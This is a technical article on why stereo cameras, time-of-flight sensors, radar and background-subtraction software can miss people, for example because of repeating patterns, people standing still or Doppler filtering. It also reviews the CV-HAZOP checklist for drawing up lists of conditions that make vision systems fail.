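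Many programs also repeat the search in reverse, from the right image to the left, and discard pixels where the two results disagree. This catches many errors but is unreliable on repeated patterns. If the first search picks the stripe to the left of the correct one, the reverse search can be off by one stripe to the right and return to the starting point. The results then agree, so the program keeps the false match.

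### Using the surroundings of a patch

A smoothness constraint penalises neighbouring pixels that have very different disparities. Semi-global matching, a widely used method, applies this penalty along several directions in the image. A collar or pocket that has only one good match can then determine the distance of the stripes beside it.

The same penalty can spread a wrong answer. Suppose each pixel of the jacket were independently assigned one of the five candidates with equal probability. About three fifths of the pixels would still fall inside the detection zone, which should be enough to stop the robot. A strong smoothness constraint tends to give the whole chest the same answer, so the result looks cleaner but may be entirely wrong.

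*A Comparative Evaluation of SGM Variants* (2019) tested versions of semi-global matching on images that included a patterned carpet. All versions handled repeating patterns about equally well when the images were perfectly aligned, but those that first match a shrunken image and then refine the result did better when alignment was imperfect. Heat can cause this kind of misalignment, so a camera that handles a pattern correctly in the morning may fail on the same pattern after warming up.

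### A third camera

A third camera helps because the false distances depend on the camera spacing and the true distance does not. For the striped jacket, cameras 0.1 m apart allow false distances of 1, 1.33 and 4 m, and infinity. Cameras 0.15 m apart allow 1, 1.2, 1.5, 3 and 6 m, and infinity. Between 1 m and infinity, only the true distance of 2 m is consistent with both spacings.

In *A Multiple-Baseline Stereo*, Okutomi and Kanade (1993) calculate the matching cost for each pair of cameras as a function of distance and add the costs. False matches from different pairs fall at different distances, so the total has one clear minimum even on a repeating pattern.

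Two camera pairs with spacings *B₁* and *B₂* share a false distance whenever *k/B₁ = m/B₂* for whole numbers *k* and *m*. If the second spacing is exactly double the first, every false match of the narrow pair is also a false match of the wide one. Cameras 0.2 m apart would also place the jacket at 4 m. Designers should therefore avoid simple ratios between spacings, but no fixed set of spacings makes every pattern equally easy to resolve when the images are noisy.

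Zhao and colleagues suggest a simpler version with two complete stereo cameras in slightly different positions. The cameras produce false points in different places, so the software keeps only the points that both cameras detect in the same place. This takes more processing power, and the rejected points leave gaps that the machine still has to handle safely.

### Projecting a pattern onto the scene

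Some stereo cameras project an irregular infrared pattern onto the scene. The pattern gives each stripe or slat its own markings, so the software can tell them apart. It also helps with blank walls, a problem that uniqueness checks cannot fix.

Sunlight is the main weakness of the projected pattern. Zhao and colleagues say that bright sun washing out the pattern is a common cause of false depth, and that even lines printed on a flat surface can then confuse the camera. Their projector uses 150 milliwatts by default and 360 at most. Going from default to maximum power makes the pattern 2.4 times as bright, but extends the distance at which it is equally visible by only about 55%.

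A filter that blocks much of the visible light and lets the infrared pattern through also helps. In a demonstration by Zhao and colleagues, it removed the false depth on a camping mat with vertical ribs. Intel built such a filter into a camera for warehouse robots and expects it to reduce problems with repeating patterns. But the filter can't remove the infrared light in sunlight, so a robot that handles a slatted door well indoors still needs testing with sunlight on the same door.

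### Learned stereo networks

Neural networks now outperform older stereo methods on standard test images. *Benchmarking stereo reconstruction for 3D printable Martian terrain models* (2026) compared semi-global matching, an older method, with RAFT-Stereo, a neural network, on the Middlebury collection of indoor scenes. Semi-global matching produced a disparity for 76.3% of the pixels that had a known answer, and RAFT-Stereo produced one for all of them. Errors exceeded 4 pixels at 12.6% of evaluated pixels with semi-global matching and 3.1% with RAFT-Stereo.

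Estimating a distance for every pixel is convenient for mapping but can be a drawback for safety. Where the two images leave the distance ambiguous, the network may still output a plausible but wrong value, while a missing value at least gives the controller a reason to stop. These scores also cover whole images, and repeating patterns may fill only a small part of each.

Many networks still struggle with repeated patterns because they compare features calculated from a limited area around each pixel. If the surroundings repeat too, the features are almost identical. *Global Regulation and Excitation via Attention Tuning for Stereo Matching* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added context from the whole search line and from the wider image to an existing network. On computer-generated scenes, this reduced the average error for points visible to both cameras by 30%, from 0.194 to 0.135 pixels.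 Adding only the context along the search line reduced it to 0.153 pixels.

Large errors matter more than the average error for detecting people, since a false match on the striped jacket is wrong by 20 pixels. The share of visible points with errors above 3 pixels fell by less, from 0.63% to 0.49%. Li and colleagues also trained the same kind of network only on artificial images and tested it on real driving images, where the error rate barely changed, from 6.0% to 5.9%. They show example images with better results on repeating textures but give no separate score for these textures, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

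Xing and colleagues inserted patterned patches designed to mislead stereo systems into driving images and measured the distance that RAFT-Stereo assigned to them. In their example, the true distance was 7 m.

| Pattern on the patch | Distance from the network |
|---|---|
| Plain repeats | 7.1 m |
| Repeats with horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Repeats with vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Repeats with gaps in both directions | 14.1 m |

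Plain repetition hardly affected the network, so a striped jacket might not either. Regular vertical gaps nearly doubled the estimated distance, which fits the argument about direction and raises concern about slats and railings. But Xing and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the effect, and it was weaker when the patch was close to the camera. Patches they optimised further also misled a real Intel camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also identified repeated blocks as one of the three features that most mislead stereo networks. Neither study measured how many people a detection system would miss.

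Newer networks still have this problem. *MLG-Stereo* (2026) examined its five worst results on Middlebury and found the remaining errors mainly around thin railings, hollow structures and edges beside weak texture. Railings combine repetition with gaps that show the background, so these results do not show how much of the error comes from repetition alone. *CogStereo* (2025) also lists repeating patterns among the areas where learned matching often fails.

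Makers can overlook such errors if they test on ideal surfaces. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026), from a stereo-camera company, criticises the usual test on a flat board with artificial texture because it makes matching too easy and overstates accuracy. The company instead photographs people and complex objects, and compares its fast matching software with a slower, more accurate program. This test is more realistic, but it will record no error if both programs produce the same false match. A laser scanner or tape measure would be a safer reference for striped clothing and slatted walls.

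### Similar ambiguities in other sensors

Many time-of-flight cameras make their light flicker at a steady frequency and measure how far the returning flicker lags behind. The lag starts again from zero after a full cycle, so the measured distance does too. The distance between repeats is

*R = c / (2 f_m)*

where *c* is the speed of light and *f_m* the flicker frequency. At 50 MHz, *R* is 3 m, so a wall at 4 m appears at 1 m. This error always places objects too near, which causes false alarms.

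Designers usually remove the ambiguity by measuring at two frequencies, much as a third camera does for stereo. At 60 MHz the distance repeats every 2.5 m, and the two readings together repeat only every 15 m. But noise can then cause a dangerous error by making a person seem farther away. A person at 1 m gives a reading of 1 m at both frequencies. Those readings also nearly fit a person at about 4 m, because the possible distances include 3.5 m at 60 MHz and 4 m at the other frequency. If noise makes the 60 MHz reading more than 25 cm longer than the other, the software will choose the farther distance.

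Metal guard rails can create false radar echoes, called ghosts. A radio wave may bounce from the rail to the side of the car and back to the rail before it reaches the radar. If the rail is 3 m away, the echo appears at 6 m after one extra round trip and at 9 m after two. A rail can also act as a mirror and add a second image of a person on its far side. The real echo usually remains, so the main result is a false alarm. But if software deletes echoes near the rail as likely ghosts, it may miss a person who is actually walking there.

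### Patterns and single-image detectors

A repeating pattern cannot give a single-camera detector the false distances derived above, because the detector does not match two images. It can still miss a person if stripes break up the outline or the clothing resembles the background. Subaru warns about pedestrians who are next to a wall or wearing clothes similar in colour to their surroundings. Its system uses a stereo camera but also has to recognise a clear human contour, so single cameras probably have the same difficulty.

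There is little measured evidence on ordinary patterned clothing. The IIHS night tests with reflective strips come closest, but the strips were very bright, so the effect of their pattern can't be separated from the effect of their brightness. Strips around arms and legs also run mostly across the body, so the tests provide little evidence about vertical stripes. A better test would use the same dummy in plain and vertically striped clothes of equal average brightness, first in front of a plain wall and then in front of a slatted one.

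## Moving backgrounds and people who stand still

Some systems rely on movement to detect people. Moving objects behind a person can confuse these systems, and they can miss a person who stands still.

The second weakness is especially dangerous around factory robots. Suppose a worker walks into a robot's cell, the sensor detects the movement and the robot stops. The worker then crouches to free a jammed part and hardly moves for a minute. If the sensor treats the zone as empty and the controller restarts the robot automatically, the arm will start moving with the worker still inside.

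### How a still person fades into the background

A fixed camera can find people by comparing each image with a stored picture of the empty scene. *Image Segmentation in Video Sequences* (Friedman and Russell, 2013, first presented in 1997) traces the roots of this method, called background subtraction, to 19th-century photography. When photographers exposed a film for much longer than passers-by took to cross the view, only the background remained.

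In the simplest digital version, which *Background Subtraction for Online Calibration of Baseline RSS in RF Sensing Networks* (2012) sets out, the software marks a pixel as foreground when its brightness *I* differs from the stored brightness *B* by more than a threshold. The stored picture has to follow changes in daylight, so the software mixes a little of each new image into it:

*B(t) = (1 − α) B(t − 1) + α I(t)*

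where *α* is the share taken from the new image. The same update gradually absorbs a person who stands still. If the person at first differs from the background by *C₀*, the difference after *n* images is *C₀*(1 − *α*)ⁿ. With *α* = 0.01, it halves after 69 images, or about 2.8 seconds at 25 images a second.

The table shows how long a motionless person remains detectable if brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the threshold is 20.

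| Initial difference from the background | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 60 | 4.4 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 120 | 7.1 seconds | 72 seconds |

People who contrast little with the background stop being detected first. People standing still also sway a little, so their outline may stay detectable longer than the middle of their body.

The software makes the opposite error when the person leaves. After ten seconds with *α* = 0.01, the stored picture has taken on 92% of the difference between the empty background and the person. When the person from the middle row walks away, the software reports a person-shaped object in the empty spot for another four seconds.

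A smaller *α* keeps people visible for longer, but the stored picture then adapts too slowly to changes in light. If a cloud clears and the scene brightens by 4 levels a second, the stored picture with *α* = 0.01 never lags by more than 16 levels, which is below the threshold of 20. With *α* = 0.001, the lag passes the threshold after about five seconds, and the whole image is classed as foreground.

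Friedman and Russell describe the same problem on roads. When traffic is slow compared with the time constant 1/*α*, the vehicles corrupt the stored background and detection "fails completely". Earlier traffic researchers had updated only the pixels that the software had not classified as moving. This worked reasonably well, but in very slow traffic each misclassified pixel corrupted the background and caused further errors.

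In a factory, updating only those pixels would also keep a pallet left in the zone from ever joining the background, so the machine would stay stopped until someone reset the sensor. That is annoying, but safer than letting a worker who stands still become part of the background.

Friedman and Russell instead had the software learn three typical appearances for each pixel (bare road, shadow and vehicle) and update them according to how well each fits the new image. Vehicles stood out much more cleanly in their example of slow traffic, but Friedman and Russell had not yet measured whether this improved vehicle detection. The software labels the darkest appearance as shadow and the more variable of the other two as vehicle. This rule suits a stream of differently coloured cars, but it might not suit a worker who stays in the same place, because the colour of the worker's jacket doesn't change.

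### Leaves, shadows, screens and other machines

A moving background such as foliage can cause both false alarms and missed detections. Suppose a pixel alternates between a dark leaf with a brightness of 80 and bright sky at 200, spending equal time on each. The stored brightness settles near 140, so leaf and sky both differ from it by 60 and the software constantly reports movement. Raising the threshold to 70 in that part of the image stops the false alarms, but the software then misses anyone standing there whose brightness is between 70 and 210, which is probably most people.

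Storing several appearances for each pixel solves much of this problem, because a person with a pixel value of 140 matches neither the leaf nor the sky. It works less well when the background keeps taking on new appearances. *Complex Background Subtraction by Pursuing Dynamic Spatio-Temporal Models* (2015) lists rippling water, heavy rain and sudden changes of light among the difficult cases, and includes a scene with curtains waving around a person.

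Moving shadows can create false objects and also make the software merge two workers into one. According to Friedman and Russell, shadows sometimes made traffic systems count up to 50% too many or too few vehicles. A simple brightness rule does not remove the shadows, because a shaded white line can still be brighter than sunlit tarmac.

A changing screen or a robot arm swinging through the view also creates foreground where there is no person. Designers can set the software to ignore that part of the image, but it will then also miss a worker who stands in front of the screen or reaches in beside the arm. The IEC specification for stereo safety cameras does not cover changing backgrounds, so compliance with it gives little assurance in such places.

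### When the camera moves too

On a moving robot or car, almost every pixel changes from one image to the next, so the software can't find people by comparing each image with a stored picture of the scene. It first has to estimate the machine's own movement, or ego-motion, and work out how the fixed scene should shift, then look for anything that moves differently, which may be a person.

A turning camera can shift the image more than a walking person does. If a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels takes ten images a second and turns at 20 degrees per second, the scene moves by 28 pixels between images. A person 10 metres away who walks across the view at 1 metre per second adds only 8. If the software's estimate of the turn is off by 1 degree per second, everything appears to move by an extra 1.4 pixels between images, which for an object 10 metres away is equivalent to moving sideways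 at 17 cm per second.

Driving in a straight line is harder to correct for because near objects shift more in the image than distant ones, so the software needs the distance to each point as well as the robot's speed. Without those distances, a person can appear to move at the same rate as the background.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels faces sideways from a robot driving at 1 metre per second. A person 4 metres away walks in the same direction at half the robot's speed, in front of a wall 8 metres away. In the image, the wall moves at 800 × 1 / 8 = 100 pixels per second, and the person moves at 800 × 0.5 / 4 = 100 pixels per second. Software that relies only on movement in the image will group the person with the wall. A stereo camera or lidar could separate them by distance.

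People on a collision course can also be hard to detect by their movement. If a robot and a pedestrian both keep a steady speed and direction and are about to meet, the pedestrian stays at the same angle from the robot. For example, if the robot travels at 2 metres per second and a pedestrian 6 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side walks towards its path at 1 metre per second, they will meet in three seconds, yet the pedestrian stays 400 pixels from the centre of the image. A building 60 metres ahead, at the same place in the image, moves only 1.3 pixels between frames, so the two look almost equally still. But the pedestrian grows about 8 pixels taller with each frame, so software that measures growth as well as sideways movement is much more likely to detect them.

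### Doppler radar and stationary echoes

Radar measures movement directly, through the Doppler shift in the echo's frequency:

*f_D = 2v / λ*

where *v* is the speed along the line between the radar and the object, and *λ* is the wavelength. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so a person who approaches at 1.6 metres per second shifts the echo by 640 Hz. *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (2019) explains that swinging arms and legs add a distinctive pattern of further shifts.

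Walls, floors and parked vehicles also return echoes, often much stronger than a person's. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) leaves stationary detections out of its analysis because nobody can tell whether they are false or come from the ground. Many systems discard stationary detections, which removes most of the clutter but may also remove a person standing still.

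*SAFERad* (Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues, 2025), a study from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a radar filter that corrects each echo for the car's own motion and keeps only those with a speed of at least 0.5 metres per second. The filter can also discard echoes from people who are walking, because radar measures only movement towards or away from it. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, within about 18 degrees of straight across the radar's view, falls below the limit, except for their swinging limbs.

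*Harmonic MUSIC Method for mmWave Radar-based Vital Sign Estimation* (2024) uses a gentler filter that subtracts a moving average of the signal, which is a form of background subtraction for radar. A breathing person should remain detectable because the chest keeps moving. The average must adapt slowly, because one that adapts within a fraction of a second will also follow the chest and remove much of the breathing signal.

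A January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, is an early example of trouble with stationary objects. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a vehicle that changed lanes, revealing a parked fire truck. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Tesla detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before it hit the truck at about 31 mph (50 km/h), and its automatic braking did not activate. The system needed the radar and the camera to agree before it braked. NTSB does not attribute the late detection to a Doppler filter, so the crash does not establish why stationary objects are hard to detect.

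### Radar on a moving car

To a radar on a moving car, stationary objects also have a Doppler shift. A fixed object at an angle *θ* from the direction of travel has a relative speed of −*v* cos *θ*, where *v* is the car's speed and the minus sign means the object is getting closer. The radar can use this relation to estimate the car's speed, as in *RadarTrack* (2025), and then identify the echoes that do not fit the relation.

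*RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) suppresses echoes from stationary objects before a neural network detects road users. Strong echoes leak into neighbouring directions, so the method removes the same band of speeds in every direction. For a car moving at 10 metres per second, the band can run from −10 to 0 metres per second. The table shows how this would affect echoes from a person straight ahead.

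| Person's movement | Speed relative to the car (m/s) | Main echo |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | −10 | Suppressed |
| Crossing the road | −10 | Suppressed |
| Walking away from the car at 1.5 m/s | −8.5 | Suppressed |
| Walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s | −11.5 | Kept |

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses a small portion of moving objects, mainly road users ahead who travel the same way much more slowly. This group may be a small portion of all traffic, but it includes nearly all pedestrians walking ahead of a car in the same direction. The pedestrians in the middle two rows can be detected only if the movement of their limbs shifts part of the echo outside the band.

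On about 10,000 test frames, the method reached an average precision of 66.9% for people, 16.5 percentage points above the best earlier method, and 93.5% for cars. The score for people probably overstates how safe the method is for pedestrians, because the researchers labelled only moving road users and checked that each was visible after filtering. The score therefore excludes people standing still and probably many of those whom the filter removed.

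Radar can also give the same reading for two different speeds, much as a time-of-flight camera can for two different distances. The radar in this study covers speeds from about −23 to +23 metres per second, and speeds outside that range wrap around to the other end of the scale. Fang and colleagues mention another dataset whose radar covers only about ±2.5 metres per second, so its readings repeat every 5 metres per second. With that radar, a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 metres per second would have the same Doppler reading as the road surface.

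Software can label radar echoes from stationary objects without deleting them. *Image Frame Dynamic Object Segmentation and Ego Motion Estimation* (2026), which combines radar with a camera, labels echoes as part of the static environment if they fit the car's own movement. A person standing still would get that label too, but a system that keeps the echo can still use it if the camera recognises a person there.

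### A reflector that imitates breathing

A radar can detect a person standing still from the movement of their breathing, if its software is designed to do so. The IEC (2023) calls tiny movements such as those of the chest "static residual movement" in TS 61496-5, its specification for radar-based protective devices on machines. The specification requires the device to detect the smallest specified target within the stated response time, whether the target is stationary or moving at any speed up to 1.6 metres per second.

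Nafisi, in *TI mmWave and IEC 61496-5 Functional Tests* (2024), describes several of the specification's tests that Texas Instruments ran on its own 60 GHz chips. This is a vendor's account, not an independent certification. A motor moved a small metal corner reflector 2 mm forward and 2 mm back at 2 mm per second to imitate breathing.

The radar can register such a small movement because the phase of the echo, its position within the wave's cycle, changes with distance. The wave travels out and back, so a movement of *ΔR* changes the phase by

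*Δφ = 4π ΔR / λ*

For 2 mm at a wavelength of 5 mm, this gives 5.0 radians, or 288 degrees, which should be easy to measure if the echo is strong enough.

The reflector is hard to detect because it moves at only 2 mm per second, which produces a Doppler shift of just 0.8 Hz. A radar that analyses 50 milliseconds of signal at a time can only distinguish speeds that differ by about 50 mm per second, so it can't tell the reflector from the walls by speed. Texas Instruments had configured the chip to discard detections with zero Doppler, and Nafisi says the tests required special "fine motion" processing to detect the reflector. A product with the same chip but without that processing might miss a motionless worker.

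The chip detected the reflector about 100 milliseconds after it began to move. Texas Instruments chose 5.5 metres as the maximum distance for the tests. According to Nafisi, the specification requires a reflector with a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) of 0.17 m². The company used one of 0.14 m², which is slightly harder to detect.

Another test adds a reflector outside the detection zone with a cross-section of 40 m², almost 300 times that of the small one. The company tested it first standing still and then moving at the same slow speed as the small reflector. In both cases the radar detected the small reflector in the zone. The moving case is demanding because Doppler cannot separate two objects with the same speed, so the radar has to rely on distance and direction. But the test does not imitate a forklift driving past, which produces echoes at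 many speeds and from changing directions.

Texas Instruments' account is consistent with the specification's general requirements. The IEC lists separate tests for moving and stationary targets, as well as tests with moving and static interfering objects. But the specification covers only adults in industrial settings and does not consider radars mounted on moving machines. A pass is therefore little evidence of how a radar would perform on a tractor or a mobile robot, whose own vibration could easily exceed 2 mm. Nafisi also leaves out the tests for temperature, humidity, vibration and shock.

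### Real people standing still

A reflector always faces the radar, while people turn away and stand close together. In *mmCounter*, Toha, Lu and Nirjon (2025) had two people stand side by side, 15 cm apart, in front of a radar. The radar detected only one of them. It returned many more points when they walked.

The researchers then trained a neural network to count people from the radar signal. It detected only 25% of people standing still, whereas an earlier study by another group had detected 69% of moving people. The two studies used different radars and rooms, but the detection rate was lower for people standing still even though the radar used in that study had the higher resolution.

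Their main method detects breathing and locates the source of each signal. It found 86% of people in familiar rooms but only 53% in a new, more difficult one. The breathing signal also weakens when people stand sideways or with their backs to the radar, a common position for someone working at a machine.

Toha and colleagues designed the system to count people in dense groups, which is harder than detecting that a zone is occupied. If seven people stand in a robot's cell, detecting one of them is enough to keep the robot stopped, so their results are not miss rates for a safety device. The drop in an unfamiliar room still suggests that a radar tested in one hall may perform worse when installed in another.

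### Detectors that do not need movement

Most learned camera detectors process each image separately and recognise people by their appearance. They have no stored background that could absorb a person, so somebody who stands still for an hour should be as easy to detect as in the first second. Motion alone, such as waving leaves, does not trigger them. For a camera, such a detector is probably the best protection against the failures of background subtraction, provided the image is good and the person looks enough like those in the training data.

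Movement can still cause errors in these detectors by blurring people, especially in dim light with long exposures, or by hiding them behind moving objects. People in the background cause another problem, because many detectors delete heavily overlapping boxes as duplicates. For example, if one person stands 5 metres away and another of the same size passes directly behind at 6 metres, the farther person's box covers about 69% of the nearer person's, which exceeds a typical limit of 50%. If the farther person's box has the higher confidence score, the detector deletes the nearer person's box, and the machine acts on a distance that is a metre too long.

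A single image also cannot always show whether a person is real, so a detector may report someone pictured on an advertising screen or a poster. Background subtraction would at least treat the poster as background, because it doesn't move.

Many systems then link detections from successive images into tracks, which brings back some dependence on movement. Suppose a worker walking at 1.5 metres per second disappears behind a passing forklift and stops there. After one second, the tracker predicts a position 1.5 metres farther on. If it accepts only matches within a metre of that position, it starts a new track when the worker reappears. Brühl and colleagues say that their kind of radar system needs three to five measurements, about 50 milliseconds apart, to establish a new track. A car at 30 km/h travels up to 2 metres in that time.

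Low measurement rates make such errors larger. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, which moves 5 metres between scans, so a tracker that assumes it is stationary searches for it in the wrong place. The study uses Doppler to estimate the starting speed but sets any estimate below 2 metres per second to zero, which is reasonable for vehicles but would not help with a walking person.

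Filters can also remove people before tracking begins. Brühl and colleagues used recordings of real streets but changed the car's planned path to lead towards pedestrians and cyclists. Even the mildest of four filters for weak echoes removed 53% of the radar points on these people. Another 15% remained but had too few neighbours for the software to group them into an object. A person usually returns several points, so these figures do not mean that the radar missed half the people.

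When the researchers switched the filter off around points in the car's path, the share of points grouped into objects rose from 32% to 77%. The total number of grouped points also rose by 78%, but the recordings do not show which points came from real stationary objects and which from noise. The change preserves more evidence of people, but it could make the car brake unnecessarily more often.

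## How lists of difficult conditions are drawn up

A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms. Most are noise, but even the small share that a camera might produce is too large to test. Testers instead list the conditions that make images difficult, such as glare or a striped wall, and pick example images of each. How they draw up this list matters because they will probably never test a condition that is missing from it.

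### A hazard study of computer vision

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, engineers combine a parameter of a chemical plant, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "Reverse flow" prompts them to consider what would happen if the liquid ran backwards, which they might otherwise have overlooked.

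Safety engineers also use failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its causes. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP because it works when engineers know little about the system at the start, and because its guide words prompt ideas.

Their study follows light from its source, through a medium such as air, to the objects in the scene and on to the camera, where it becomes data for an algorithm. Anything that causes information to be lost along the way counts as a hazard. They list each hazard under the place where the loss first occurs, so glare is listed under the light source even if it makes the software miss a person.

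This gives seven locations, because the study separates single objects from groups of objects, and the camera's optics from its electronics. The table shows how many parameters each location has in the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*.

| Location | Parameters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 8 | Intensity, position, beam |
| Medium | 5 | Transparency, particles |
| Single object | 10 | Size, texture, reflectance |
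| Several objects | 7 | Occlusion, shadowing |
| Camera optics and mechanics | 12 | Field of view, focus, aperture |
| Camera electronics | 5 | Exposure, resolution, noise |
| Algorithm | 6 | Calibration, history, trained models |

Zendel and colleagues pair each of 52 parameters with each of 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. Seven of the guide words are standard in any HAZOP. The team added the other ten to cover space and time. For example, "spatial periodic" covers anything that repeats across the scene, and "faster/slower" covers anything that changes at an unexpected rate.

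At least three authors worked on each location. They first interpreted the combinations separately, then compared and discussed their results. The whole exercise took a year. They kept a combination if any of them could make sense of it. Some combinations have several meanings. "More shadowing", for example, can mean that an object casts a larger shadow than expected, that the object is in shadow, or that shadow covers much of the scene. The final list had 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations.

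### Four conditions in the checklist

The checklist covers light and repeated patterns well, but it is weaker on sensor temperature and movement behind a person.

| Condition | Closest entry | Parameter and guide word | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong light | 125 | Intensity of light source, "more" | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Hot or cold sensor | 1237 | Quality of electronics, "before" | Noise differs from the expected level until the system has warmed up |
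| Repeated pattern | 458 | Texture of object, "spatial periodic" | Stereo software matches the wrong copies and calculates false depth |
| Movement | 284 | Position of object, "other than" | The software mistakes the camera's own movement for an object's |

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has no parameter for sensor temperature. The effects of temperature appear in several separate entries, including those on thermal noise (1217 to 1220) and on a lens that changes shape with the environment until the calibration no longer fits (1002). Entry 1082 mentions operating temperature, but only as a cause of changes in polarisation, which have little influence on the image even in extreme cases.

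The effects of heat are scattered across the list because the study sorts hazards by what happens to the information, and heat affects it in several places at once. A tester who works through the list may well test noise, blur and poor calibration one at a time without ever heating the camera, even though heating it would produce all three together.

No entry describes a moving background behind a person. Entry 284 concerns a moving camera, and entry 305 covers an object that moves fast enough to blur. Entry 1380 is the closest to the case of a motionless worker who becomes part of a stored background. It describes an algorithm that keeps learning while in use and may eventually treat critical situations as normal if they occur repeatedly.

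The list better covers some failures that surprised people later. Entry 484 describes an object that reflects light in a direction that seems to break the law of reflection, as the tape on a safety vest does. Entry 479 covers highly reflective objects, which can overexpose the camera. Both entries existed years before ADAC's tests with reflective clothing. The list also includes an exposure control that can't keep up with changing light (137), as at a tunnel exit, and regularly spaced objects that stereo software confuses with one another (585), such as fence posts.

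Matches like these are easy to find in hindsight because the list has well over a thousand rows, and most failures will resemble at least one of them. To find ADAC's problem in advance, someone would have had to pick out entry 484, realise that it applied to safety clothing, and put that clothing on a dummy. The checklist doesn't rank entries by how often they occur or how much harm they do, so it gives no help in choosing which ones deserve that effort.

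It also covers only part of human detection. The model deals with cameras and light, so it leaves out radar clutter and Doppler filters. People appear only as "objects", so an engineer has to recognize that a worker lying on the floor falls under entry 346, an object in an unusual orientation.

### What was missing from stereo test images

The team then used the list to check three sets of stereo images: KITTI, which contains driving recordings, and the 2006 and 2014 versions of Middlebury, which show indoor scenes. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 289 relevant to stereo vision and 552 not applicable. They could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone.

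KITTI contained the most hazards. It is the largest of the three sets, and its outdoor scenes were the least controlled. Some of its images have motion blur or reflections on the windscreen. Across all three sets, most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, surfaces with little texture, or objects hiding one another. These included the strong light source in entry 125.

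All three sets lacked many hazards that involve several light sources, the medium (such as fog) or the sensor itself (such as noise from heat). A stereo algorithm could therefore rank first on all three sets without being tested on many of the conditions that a farm robot meets in an ordinary week.

The experts also marked the areas where hazards appeared, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on the images. A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels or if the algorithm gave no value. With two cameras 10 cm apart and a focal length of 800 pixels, a 2-pixel error can make a person at 2 metres appear to be at 2.1 metres, or a person at 10 metres appear to be at 13.

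For each algorithm, the team compared the error rate in four kinds of area:

- the exact outline of the hazard
- a box of similar size in the same place
- boxes of that size placed at random, 100 times for each hazard
- the whole image, apart from a strip at the left edge

The error rate in the random boxes was about the same as in the whole image, so the small size of the marked areas did not explain the results. Error rates were clearly higher in the boxes around hazards, and higher still within the exact outlines. This pattern held in the combined statistical test. One of the six algorithms, a method from 2014, showed the same trend, but its differences were too small to be statistically significant.

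This is decent evidence that the marked hazards are difficult for stereo software. It is weaker evidence that the checklist helps, because the comparison had no group of experts who marked difficult areas without it. Anyone experienced in stereo vision would probably mark reflections and blank walls anyway. A checklist should be most useful for finding less obvious hazards, so a fair test would count how many of these each group found.

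The results for KITTI were also erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances was affected by some of the same hazards, and often got no reading from reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. The team could score only pixels with a reading, so the worst cases may be missing from the scores. The same problem affects any test that uses one sensor to check another. If both a camera and the lidar used to check it fail to detect a person in a dark coat, the test will record neither the person nor the miss.

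These figures measure errors in depth, not how often people go undetected. A robot may still stop for a person even if its estimate of their distance is slightly wrong.

### Why counts and readings differ

The published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has 1,470 rows, numbered 0 to 1469, although the paper reports 947 entries. Part of the gap probably comes from rows that add no hazard. Some have blank cells, some are marked "MISSING", and many only refer to another row. The checklist also has 53 parameters, one more than the paper, and separate rows for "close" and "remote", which the paper treats as one guide word. A claim to have covered a certain share of the list therefore means little without the version used and the rows counted.

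The wording also leaves room for disagreement. Many entries describe something as more, faster or closer "than expected", and expectations vary between designers. A car's designer would expect some people to run at 3 metres per second, but a warehouse robot's designer would not. The entries also give no numbers, so one analyst might tick off "light source is too strong" after testing with a bright lamp, while another might insist on testing in direct sun.

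Entry 458 can lead to quite different tests depending on how it is read. Its consequence column describes a pattern too fine for the camera to resolve. Its risk column describes stereo software that matches the wrong copies of a repeated element, which also happens with coarse patterns that the camera records well. An analyst who reads the whole row might test only very fine stripes, while one who reads just the risk column would include fences and slatted walls, which are probably more important cases for a robot.

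An entry can be a hazard for some machines but not others. According to row 285, which continues the entry about confusing the camera's movement with an object's, this confusion causes no problem if only relative movement matters. A braking system that calculates the time to a collision needs only relative movement, but a system that discards everything standing still must distinguish the object's movement from the camera's, and the same error could make it discard a person.

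The stereo exercise doesn't show how often two analysts would agree, because the team divided the entries among the evaluators who marked the images. Having two people judge the same sample of entries would measure this with little extra work.

### From sensor limits to triggering conditions

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for systems that work as designed but still perform inadequately, requires engineers to identify triggering conditions but lets them choose their methods. They can start from a known weakness and look for conditions that would expose it, or start from a road condition and work out which part of the system it would impair.

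Suppose a stereo camera has lenses 10 cm apart. Its designers know that it can place an object too far away if a pattern repeats sideways at intervals of 10 cm or less. They look for such patterns where the machine will work and find a slatted door and a striped work jacket. They then consider whether the error could lead to harm. The door matters less because misjudging its distance does not by itself hide a person. But the camera could place a worker wearing the jacket outside the detection zone, so the designers list the jacket as a triggering condition. The resulting test uses a dummy 2 metres away, wearing stripes 5 cm apart.

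Designers can get the numbers for this test from the known limit, but not from the checklist. However, they have to know about the limit first. Data sheets list lens spacing and sensor noise, but usually not the weaknesses of a neural network. Carmakers could not have learned from a data sheet that reflective clothing would be a problem, for example.

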